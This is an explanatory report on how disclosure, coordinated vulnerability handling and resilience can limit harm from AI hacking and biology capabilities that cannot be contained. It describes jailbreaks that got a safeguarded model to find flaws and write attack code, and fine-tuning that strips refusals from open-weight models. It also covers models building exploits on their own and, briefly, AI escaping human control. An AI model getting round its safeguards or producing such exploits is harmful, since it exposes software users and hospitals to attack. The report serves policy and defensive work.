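# Disclosure, coordinated vulnerability handling and resilience as responses to dual-use AI that cannot be contained

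## What can be done about a dangerous AI capability besides restricting access to it?

Disclosure, coordinated vulnerability handling and resilience are three ways of reducing the harm from an AI capability that has spread too far to contain. Disclosure means telling the right people about a danger. Coordinated vulnerability handling means organising the repair of weaknesses before attackers use them. Resilience is the ability of a society or system to avoid, withstand and recover from harmful uses of the capability. Computer security specialists practised versions of all three long before modern AI. These approaches have drawn new attention because AI systems have become good at tasks that both attackers and defenders perform.

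A dual-use capability is something an AI system can do that serves both protection and attack. For example, a security researcher tests whether a server is safe by trying to break into it, and a criminal does much the same. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for cybersecurity. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the web browser Firefox. They also produced working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. That list would be useful both to the people who maintain Linux and to anyone planning to take over machines that run it.

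The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Such help could save a vaccine project whose cell cultures keep dying, but it could also help someone grow a pathogen for release. Experts disagree about how much this raises the actual risk, since an attacker must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

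### How developers and governments restrict access

Access restriction is any measure that limits who can use a capability. The most basic one is keeping a model's weights private. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and anyone who has them can run the model. This restriction works only if the weights are not stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Keeping one model's weights private also achieves little if another company publishes an equivalent model.

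A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still choose its customers. OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's Glasswing and Google's Fairwind programmes give approved security professionals capabilities that the public versions of the models may block. Vetting depends on the company's ability to tell defenders from attackers and to know which defenders matter, including people who maintain some of the world's most important software but are not large customers of any company.

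To prevent misuse by the general public, companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Staff also search past use for patterns of misuse. These measures work only while the model runs on machines that the company controls, and they are limited by how well a classifier can infer a purpose from text. Users can sometimes get past them with unusual prompts, which is known as jailbreaking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only harmless behaviour. As a result, legitimate users have more requests refused. Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

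Governments can use export controls to restrict the chips that run AI models or, more recently, access to the models themselves. These controls depend on enforcement, which has had gaps. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how Chinese firms get around the US rules on chips. Governments also have to choose the right thing to control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model, but only at the right chokepoints.

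One episode in June 2026 involved nearly all of these measures. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for trusted partners, had fewer. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to attack one. The US government learned of this and on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In later tests, the company found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could reproduce the attack code.

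The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic is an interested party, but if its comparison is right, most customers lost the models for almost three weeks while the disputed capability remained available elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) generalizes this concern, arguing that restriction is supposed to give defenders time, so its value depends on whom it delays. A well-funded attacker may find a substitute sooner than thousands of scattered defenders do.

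### Why nobody can recall open weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer has released one on the internet, it has no way to get the copies back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot fix a fault for all users at once, as the operator of a hosted model can. It can only offer a new version and hope that people switch. Safeguards are weaker too, because anyone with the weights can train the model a little further on harmful examples until it stops refusing, then run it offline, where no provider sees the requests.

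Open release can still be the right choice, because defenders can adapt an open-weight model to their own systems and use it without sending sensitive data to another company. But once the weights are public, access to them can no longer be restricted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. It concludes that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public, and adds societal resilience as a fourth research area.

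Policy proposals differ on what to do with those months. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a lasting nonproliferation regime against terrorist misuse, built on tracking advanced chips, securing weights and putting safeguards in models. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts their account of the danger but rejects the remedy, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling, so a lasting regime would have to monitor more and more people and would still become less effective. She would rather treat the delay as an adaptation buffer, the time between learning that a capability is coming and its becoming widely available, when people can build defences. On this view, a temporary restriction is worthwhile because it lengthens the buffer, but only if people use that time to prepare.

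### The life of one software flaw

A hypothetical example shows what can be done in that time. Suppose there is a small open-source library, code that other programs include, for opening image files. Browsers use it, and so does the software that displays X-rays in hospitals. Its maintainer is a volunteer who works on it in the evenings.

Each image file starts with numbers that give the picture's width and height. The library reserves enough memory for a picture of that size and copies the picture in, without checking that the numbers are correct. If they are too small, the picture overflows into neighbouring memory, and a careful attacker can choose what gets written there. The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or another system that an attacker could use. It does no damage by itself and may go unnoticed for ten years.

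Then someone builds an image file that lets an attacker take control of the computer when it is opened. That file is an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Security specialists call the vulnerability a zero-day while no fix exists because the maintainer does not know of it or has only just learned of it.

The fix, known as a patch, is two lines of code that compare the stated size with the real one. The maintainer writes it in an evening. Getting it to users takes much longer, because every company whose product contains the library must issue a new version, and each hospital remains vulnerable until it installs that version. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the missing check. A hospital that updates its software once a year may therefore be at greatest risk in the months after the patch is published.

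An AI system that can spot a missing security check in a program could do so for the program's maintainer or for a thief, and it might also write the patch or the exploit.

### What each alternative changes

If a researcher uses an open-weight model to find a software flaw, it is too late to restrict the model, but the researcher can still tell the software's maintainer privately. Disclosure changes who knows about a danger, and it applies to AI models as well as to software flaws. A developer that discovers a dangerous skill in a new model can warn the people it threatens before release. For example, after the June episode, Anthropic promised US government partners expanded early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

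Coordinated handling reduces the number of flaws that remain unfixed. Its established form is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. During the period before publication, called an embargo, the maintainer of the image library could write the patch and alert the makers of the main products that use it, so that their updates come out together.

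Resilience reduces the harm an attack does, even when the attack uses a flaw that no defender has found. If a hospital keeps its X-ray viewer on a separate part of its network, an intruder who takes over the viewer does not automatically reach the patient records. Offline backups let the hospital rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. The corresponding measures against a biological attack include vaccine stockpiles and early detection of outbreaks.

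Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort measures other than restricting access by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against its first effects or remedy the later ones. All of these measures take as given which AI capabilities exist and how far they have spread. They compare this approach to climate policy, in which countries cut emissions and also adapt to the warming that happens anyway. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion essay, Bernardi adds the example of road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, and he credits seatbelts, airbags and speed limits, among other things. This precedent suggests that adaptation can work but may be slow, since cars had been on the roads for decades by then.

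None of these policies does much alone. If the maintainer of the image library has no time to write a patch, the researcher's report protects nobody, and publishing it at the deadline tells attackers about a flaw they can still exploit. Skilled programmers cannot repair a flaw that nobody has reported to them, and a finished patch does not help a hospital with no staff to install it. Strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another, since a hospital that can survive an intrusion is less endangered by a slow repair. AI puts the most strain on getting flaws fixed once they are found. Casper and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Unless repair speeds up too, many of those vulnerabilities will be known but unfixed.

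A society's resilience also affects how much restriction it needs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight release partly by the society that receives it, so the same model could be acceptable in one place or year and too risky in another. This is a reason to pursue restriction and adaptation together. Bernardi and colleagues intend adaptation to complement restriction, and they worry that readers will take their argument as a case for dropping safeguards.

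Much of the disagreement over how to combine the two is about the offence-defence balance, that is, whether a capability or piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. A shift towards defence makes attacks harder or less damaging. The balance differs between fields. A software maker can permanently fix a flaw, but nobody can do the same for the human body's vulnerability to a new virus. The balance also depends on people's decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of quality standards for AI security tools. Without them, operators of critical systems hesitate to adopt the tools, while attackers adopt them anyway. Nobody can yet say with confidence which side AI favours overall, even in software.

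### Misuse by people, and where the argument stops

The case for adaptation concerns people who use AI to do harm. Patches and backups only help if defenders still control the machines they are repairing. Toner says her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control, because societies have long experience of criminals using new tools and have usually adapted, but have no experience of machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. They suggest measures such as mandatory human oversight and removing harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, but offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work.

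## How long can access to an AI capability be restricted?

A restriction on an AI capability works until someone not bound by it builds or publishes an equivalent. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders a model that could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. A little under five months later, by the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model that did nearly as well in tests.

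### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

How long a restriction can last depends partly on its target. Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is whichever models are most advanced at a given time. A government has a frontier target if it wants to know how fast AI is progressing, or to limit how many companies can train the best models. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Policies against misuse mostly have fixed-capability targets, because a terrorist whose model is good enough for an attack doesn't need a better one.

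Training the best model of the day takes more chips and money each year, but once one developer has reached some level of performance, others can reach it for much less. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Export controls on chips may therefore limit who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand of them, but they are useless against someone who has only eight.

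Toner contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Governments can track uranium and enrichment plants because a bomb still requires a lot of both. If the required amount kept shrinking, inspectors would have to watch more and more places, eventually including any large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The resources needed for a given AI capability are shrinking in this way, unlike those needed for a bomb.

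Several things bring the cost down. Chips improve, and researchers publish more efficient methods. A company that comes second knows the goal is reachable and can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) mentions alleged copying from US models as one reason Chinese developers have been catching up.

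Developers can also make a model considerably more skilled after its initial training run. They first train a base model on a huge body of text, then refine it in post-training, for instance by letting it practise tasks and rewarding success. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced its successor, GLM-5.3, two months later. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes all of the new model's gains to post-training on the same base model. If so, Z.ai greatly improved the model's hacking skill without a new initial training run, the most conspicuous step in making a model.

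One objection to thinking in terms of fixed capabilities is that defenders improve too. If they always have the best models, they may be able to stop attacks made with anything older, in which case the frontier is what matters. Toner thinks this can work to some extent. But somebody still has to build the better model into security products and install them on the machines that need protecting, which takes time.

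### Two ways to lengthen the adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the time between a clear forecast of a capability and its wide availability. Toner would lengthen it by forecasting capabilities earlier and delaying their spread. Developers can delay the spread by keeping a new model private for some months or by waiting before they publish an open-weight equivalent.

The other way is to forecast the capability earlier. AI companies have begun running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, such as steps towards making a bioweapon. If a trial shows that a model is close to being useful for such a task, everyone else has a reason to start preparing. Toner judged that such evidence already amounted to a clear forecast of models that help novices create known pathogens, and that the buffer for that capability had therefore begun.

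Delaying the release of a capability also keeps it from legitimate users. Forecasting the capability earlier avoids this, but a forecast alone gives defenders only a warning. Staged access gives the capability to selected defenders before, or instead of, the public, so that they can use it during the delay.

Neither method guarantees enough time. Toner acknowledges that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or that operators of critical infrastructure could be very slow to change. Tom Uren went further in Lawfare in June 2026, arguing that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should put more effort into securing their own and private systems. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how long the delay lasts.

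### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, the researchers looked for closed models that performed about as well and took the difference in release dates as the lag.

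Their first test had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as finding a flaw, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. They rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

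The second test was closer to a real intrusion. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model started with a foothold in the network and made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking skill even when new.

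AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months. In its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also much cheaper to run, at the developers' advertised prices:

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model with similar results on the narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 |
| Cost per narrow task, open model | $6.12 | $0.28 |
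| Cost per narrow task, closed model | $15.17 | $12.50 |
| Cost of one network run, open model | about $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost of one network run, closed model | about $85 | about $85 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. The DeepSeek runs were cheaper, but they also got less far into the network. Still, an attacker who can afford one attempt with the closed model could afford dozens with DeepSeek, and for some purposes many cheap attempts are as good as a few strong ones.

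The study has several limits, most of which AISI acknowledges. The simulated network had no defenders reacting to the intrusion and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. The results also do not show whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. The researchers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

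*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also places the model's cyber capabilities level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. It places the model's overall capabilities level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* likewise reports a longer overall lag for the DeepSeek model than the five months AISI found on narrow cyber tasks. On this evidence, hacking skill has been spreading faster than AI ability in general. But two models are a small sample, and the cyber figure may not hold for biology, which AISI did not test.

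### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

AISI also warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match the most recent advances. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had ever recorded. In July it was unclear how soon an open-weight model would make a similar jump, but this was known by September.

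Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept it off the market, offering it for defensive work through Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic described it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help, and expected other developers to follow. Glasswing's partners used the period of restricted access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but fixing a vulnerability takes much more work after it is found.

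Open-weight models caught up in stages. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in July and, according to NIST, did better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of how well models build exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. The company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, during which only selected security partners had access.

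Z.ai probably published the weights within a few days of 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai published them after the two-week evaluation. Lambert (2026) lists the model under August in a timeline of open-weight releases in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article on a web-hosting company's blog, CAISI called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and put it about four months behind the US frontier.

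Anthropic's own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), followed on 29 September. It concludes that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has a strong ability to build complete exploits on its own. Blanco gives the main figures. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did, so the skill was new to Z.ai's models that summer.

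Anthropic also gave GLM-5.3 to a security expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

The assessment also found that simple methods usually got past GLM-5.3's weak safeguards but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. These tests measured whether the model would agree to help with an attack, not whether the attack would have succeeded.

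Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so it benefits if governments and customers come to see open-weight models as dangerous. But CAISI's ranking also supports its finding about capability, as do tests by Irregular, an AI security firm. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This is the best result Irregular has recorded so far for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

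Z.ai has its own interest in reporting impressive numbers. It advertised a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on known vulnerabilities. noze points out that scoring well on it falls short of making a useful discovery. In the research behind CyberGym, people checked 759 software crashes caused by AI systems and confirmed nine zero-days.

Not everyone who has the weights can run them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill about 160 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. A criminal group could rent suitable machines by the hour, but the future Uren pictured, with such a model on every desk, was still some way off.

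### How much of the time is left for installing patches

The adaptation buffer for Mythos-level hacking was roughly the 143 days (4.7 months) from 7 April, when Anthropic made the capability public, to 28 August. This falls within AISI's range.

Defenders could not spend all 143 days installing patches. Suppose a Glasswing partner found a flaw on the first day and reported it to the software's maintainer under a 90-day embargo, which is common in coordinated disclosure. If the maintainer used the whole period, the patch came out on 6 July. That left users 53 days to install it before the weights of GLM-5.3 were public.

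Most flaws would have had less time, because 10,000 vulnerabilities can't all be found in one day. A flaw reported on 30 May under the same terms would have come out of embargo on 28 August, the day the new model was released, leaving users no time to install the patch first. Anything reported later could still have been unpatched at the release. But a maintainer who needed only 30 days to patch a flaw reported on 7 April would have given users 113 days to install the fix.

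If many hospitals updated their software once a year, like the hypothetical one, and their updates fell evenly across the year, only about one in seven would install the patch within 53 days.

When an embargo ends, the published patch helps attackers find the flaw it repairs. This used to take rare expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, working on its own from 18 recent Firefox security patches, built eight working exploits. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. According to Blanco, the September assessment puts the cost of one exploit for a publicly known flaw at $20.40. Users who wait to install a patch are therefore exposed to anyone with a capable model and a little money.

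The 143 days are only a rough guide to how long any particular defender had. Companies in Glasswing could use the model during the buffer, whereas a volunteer maintainer outside Glasswing had only the warning. Some attackers may have obtained similar abilities before August, for example by misusing a closed model. Others will take months to make use of GLM-5.3, if they ever do.

### Whether the spread has caused harm

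Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued on 6 October that the alarm had been exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had by every measure reached the level that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous, yet more than a month after the release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. In his view, those who warned about open-weight models had made a testable prediction and were on course to be wrong.

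Blanco, writing the next day, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. He added that Lambert had acknowledged still having much to learn about cybersecurity and expected the real answer to take years.

Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October" and then news of a very large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the costly and laborious change he now expected in how the whole industry works with software. He also saw only a thin line between technology companies having to work harder on security and public infrastructure going down.

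Part of this disagreement is about what people warned of. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". A bad but manageable year for security teams would count against Wiblin's statement but not Anthropic's.

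Lambert also has a reason to expect less damage than the test results suggest. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. That resembles what Anthropic's expert achieved and confirms that the capability is real. But an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, which is one of several steps between an exploit and actual harm.

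The absence of attributed attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace. A company that runs a closed model can find the misuse in its logs and publish a report, but no company has a record of what someone does with an open-weight model on their own machine. Investigators can seldom tell from the attack code which model helped to write it, and the attacker has no reason to say. Blanco reports Lambert's observation that closed models account for most of the documented attacks involving AI, but this may partly reflect where investigators are able to look.

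There had also been little time for attacks to come to light. Lambert's two essays appeared only 39 and 63 days after the release of the weights. Intruders often stay hidden in a network for longer than that, and victims do not always make an attack public.

The harm might be a larger number of familiar crimes that nobody thinks to connect with a particular model, rather than a spectacular attack. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single difficult task, such as finding new flaws, holds back most cybercrime. He expects the change to come from an AI agent that helps with every stage of a break-in and that criminals can run privately, and he thinks GLM-5.2 was already good enough for this. If he is right, the threshold that matters for ordinary crime is below Mythos Preview, and open-weight models crossed it by June.

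None of this shows that hidden attacks took place. Perhaps few criminals had learned to use the new model, or defenders had already fixed the flaws it was best at finding. Lambert's evidence counts against the most dramatic forecasts, since people would have noticed a collapse of hospitals or power grids even if they could not name the model responsible. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in thefts and break-ins. Even a clear rise in such crimes after August would be hard to blame on open weights, because the closed models were improving over the same months.

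## How does coordinated vulnerability disclosure work?

Defenders can use an adaptation buffer only if they have a reliable process for turning a newly found flaw into an installed patch. For software, that process is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It developed as a custom, though China and the European Union have since written parts of it into law.

Two voluntary international standards describe the software maker's role. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the maker's dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing warnings. ISO/IEC 30111 covers its internal work, from checking a report to releasing a fix.

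### From a private report to an installed patch

Suppose a researcher finds the missing check in the hypothetical image library. She first has to work out whom to tell. Large companies publish a security address or a web form, but a small project may list only its maintainer's e-mail address. (The route is even less settled for flaws in AI models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that researchers often do not know where to report them.) Her report explains the flaw, lists the versions she tested, includes an image file that triggers it and gives the date she plans to publish.

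In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the Go programming language, describes coordinated disclosure as an exchange. He says the researcher gives the maintainers an insight into their software and keeps it confidential while they work on a fix. In return, the maintainers owe the researcher a quick reply, an investigation and public credit.

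If the maker doesn't reply, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which looks for a working contact, passes on the report and can publish a warning itself. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company will aim to call in a coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30. The security firm modzero publishes the details after 14 days if the maker has ignored several attempts at contact.

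After receiving the report, the maintainer tries to reproduce the problem. Many reports fail at this point. A platform through which US government agencies receive reports about their own systems got 7,058 submissions in 2023, according to The Record. Fewer than one in six (1,094) were valid, and the agencies fixed 872 of those.

A maker may also reject a report that the finder still believes in, or accept it but decline to fix the flaw. In either case, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, publishes the technical details and its own assessment of the maker's response, according to its disclosure FAQ (Project Zero, 2019). If the maker does not consider the problem worth a security fix, there is no reason to keep it secret.

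The maintainer then rates the flaw's severity, usually on a scale from 0 to 10 called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score reflects how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage could result, and maintainers often use it to decide which flaw to repair first. The finder and the maintainer may disagree about the score, and neither may know everywhere the code is used. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told the journalist Kim Zetter's publication that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk, because other firms build its code into medical devices and banking machines. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure*, which sets out Project Zero's current rules, that severity should not affect the date of publication, because mild flaws are no harder for attackers to find than severe ones.

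Writing the patch may take an evening, but the maintainer also has to check that it does not break anything else and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. Project Zero has found several times that a first patch was incomplete or introduced a new flaw. The finder can help by suggesting a patch or testing one.

Open-source developers often discuss changes in public, which can accidentally reveal a vulnerability that was meant to stay secret. Openwall runs a private mailing list that gives makers of Linux systems early warnings, and it keeps a log of the reports. One flaw in the Linux kernel reached the private list on 15 January 2023, six days after a message about it had appeared on a public list.

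During the repair, the flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The kernel flaw just mentioned is CVE-2023-0394. The number makes it clear when a hospital's scanning software, a supplier's warning and a news report refer to the same flaw. Many large software makers can assign numbers for their own products, and if one refuses, the finder can appeal to the organisation that supervises it. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds details such as severity scores, but it has had a backlog since 2024. NIST, which runs the database, asked for ideas on modernising it in August 2026. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded with *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, which proposes four structural changes to the CVE system.

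When the patch is ready, the maintainer releases it with an advisory, a notice listing the affected versions and what users should do. A maintainer worried about bad publicity may release the patch without an advisory. Attackers can still learn of the flaw from the patch, while users don't know the update is urgent, so the finder may publish a warning herself. The full technical details, sometimes including code that demonstrates the flaw, may come out with the patch or some weeks later.

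The hospital remains vulnerable until it installs an update to its X-ray viewer that contains the repaired library. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, points out that the danger can last much longer when products are slow to adopt an upstream fix such as the library's. In July 2025 the team therefore began a trial in which it announced that it had found a flaw within about a week of reporting it. The announcements did not describe the flaw, but were meant to give companies further down the chain time to prepare. Beyond such warnings, a finder can do little to make anyone install a patch.

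### Why finders set deadlines

In 1988 a self-spreading program, the Morris worm, disrupted much of the early internet, and the US defence research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). In its early years the centre passed reports of flaws to software makers privately and said little in public until the makers had a fix. Critics complained that this let the makers take as long as they liked to fix flaws. In 1993 some of these critics started Bugtraq, a mailing list on which anyone could publish the full details of a flaw.

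Supporters of full disclosure, as immediate publication came to be called, reasonably argued that administrators could not protect themselves from a flaw they had never heard of, and that public embarrassment gave the maker a reason to fix it quickly. But publication also revealed the flaw to attackers before a patch existed. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy".

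By then, a compromise was forming. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a patch was ready. Microsoft and others used the term "responsible disclosure", which many researchers resented because it implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. In 2010 Microsoft proposed the more neutral word "coordinated".

Makers preferred a version with no deadline, in which they decided when to publish. Project Zero's researchers had worked that way for over a decade before the team existed, and they report that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. These delays mattered because the researchers had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws. So when Google launched the team in 2014, it gave every maker a 90-day deadline, which is also meant to speed up repair.

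Microsoft and Apple complained when Google's Project Zero team published flaws in Windows and Mac OS that they had not yet fixed. According to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero bug reporting rules softened*, Google then added a 14-day grace period for makers that had already scheduled a patch. Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, while the remaining 60 became public without a patch.

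When attackers are already using a flaw, Google gives makers seven days instead of 90, because more devices or accounts are compromised with each day of delay. Google admits that a week may be too short for some makers to finish a patch.

### Project Zero's current terms

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero gave makers 90 days to release a patch. If they met the deadline, it waited another 30 days before publishing the details so users could install the patch. On 13 November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days and the grace period. It now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not there is a patch. This period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The deadline for flaws already under attack is still seven days.

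Project Zero's *90+30 policy* illustrated the old terms with patches released 47 and 83 days after the report. The table adds a quicker maker and shows when the technical details would come out under each policy:

| Policy | Patch on day 25 | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 + 30 (until November 2026) | 30 days after patch | 30 days after patch | 30 days after patch |
| 90 days (current) | 65 days after patch | 43 days after patch | 7 days after patch |
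| 60 days (from February 2027) | 35 days after patch | 13 days after patch | 23 days before patch |
| 30 days (from January 2028) | 5 days after patch | 17 days before patch | 53 days before patch |

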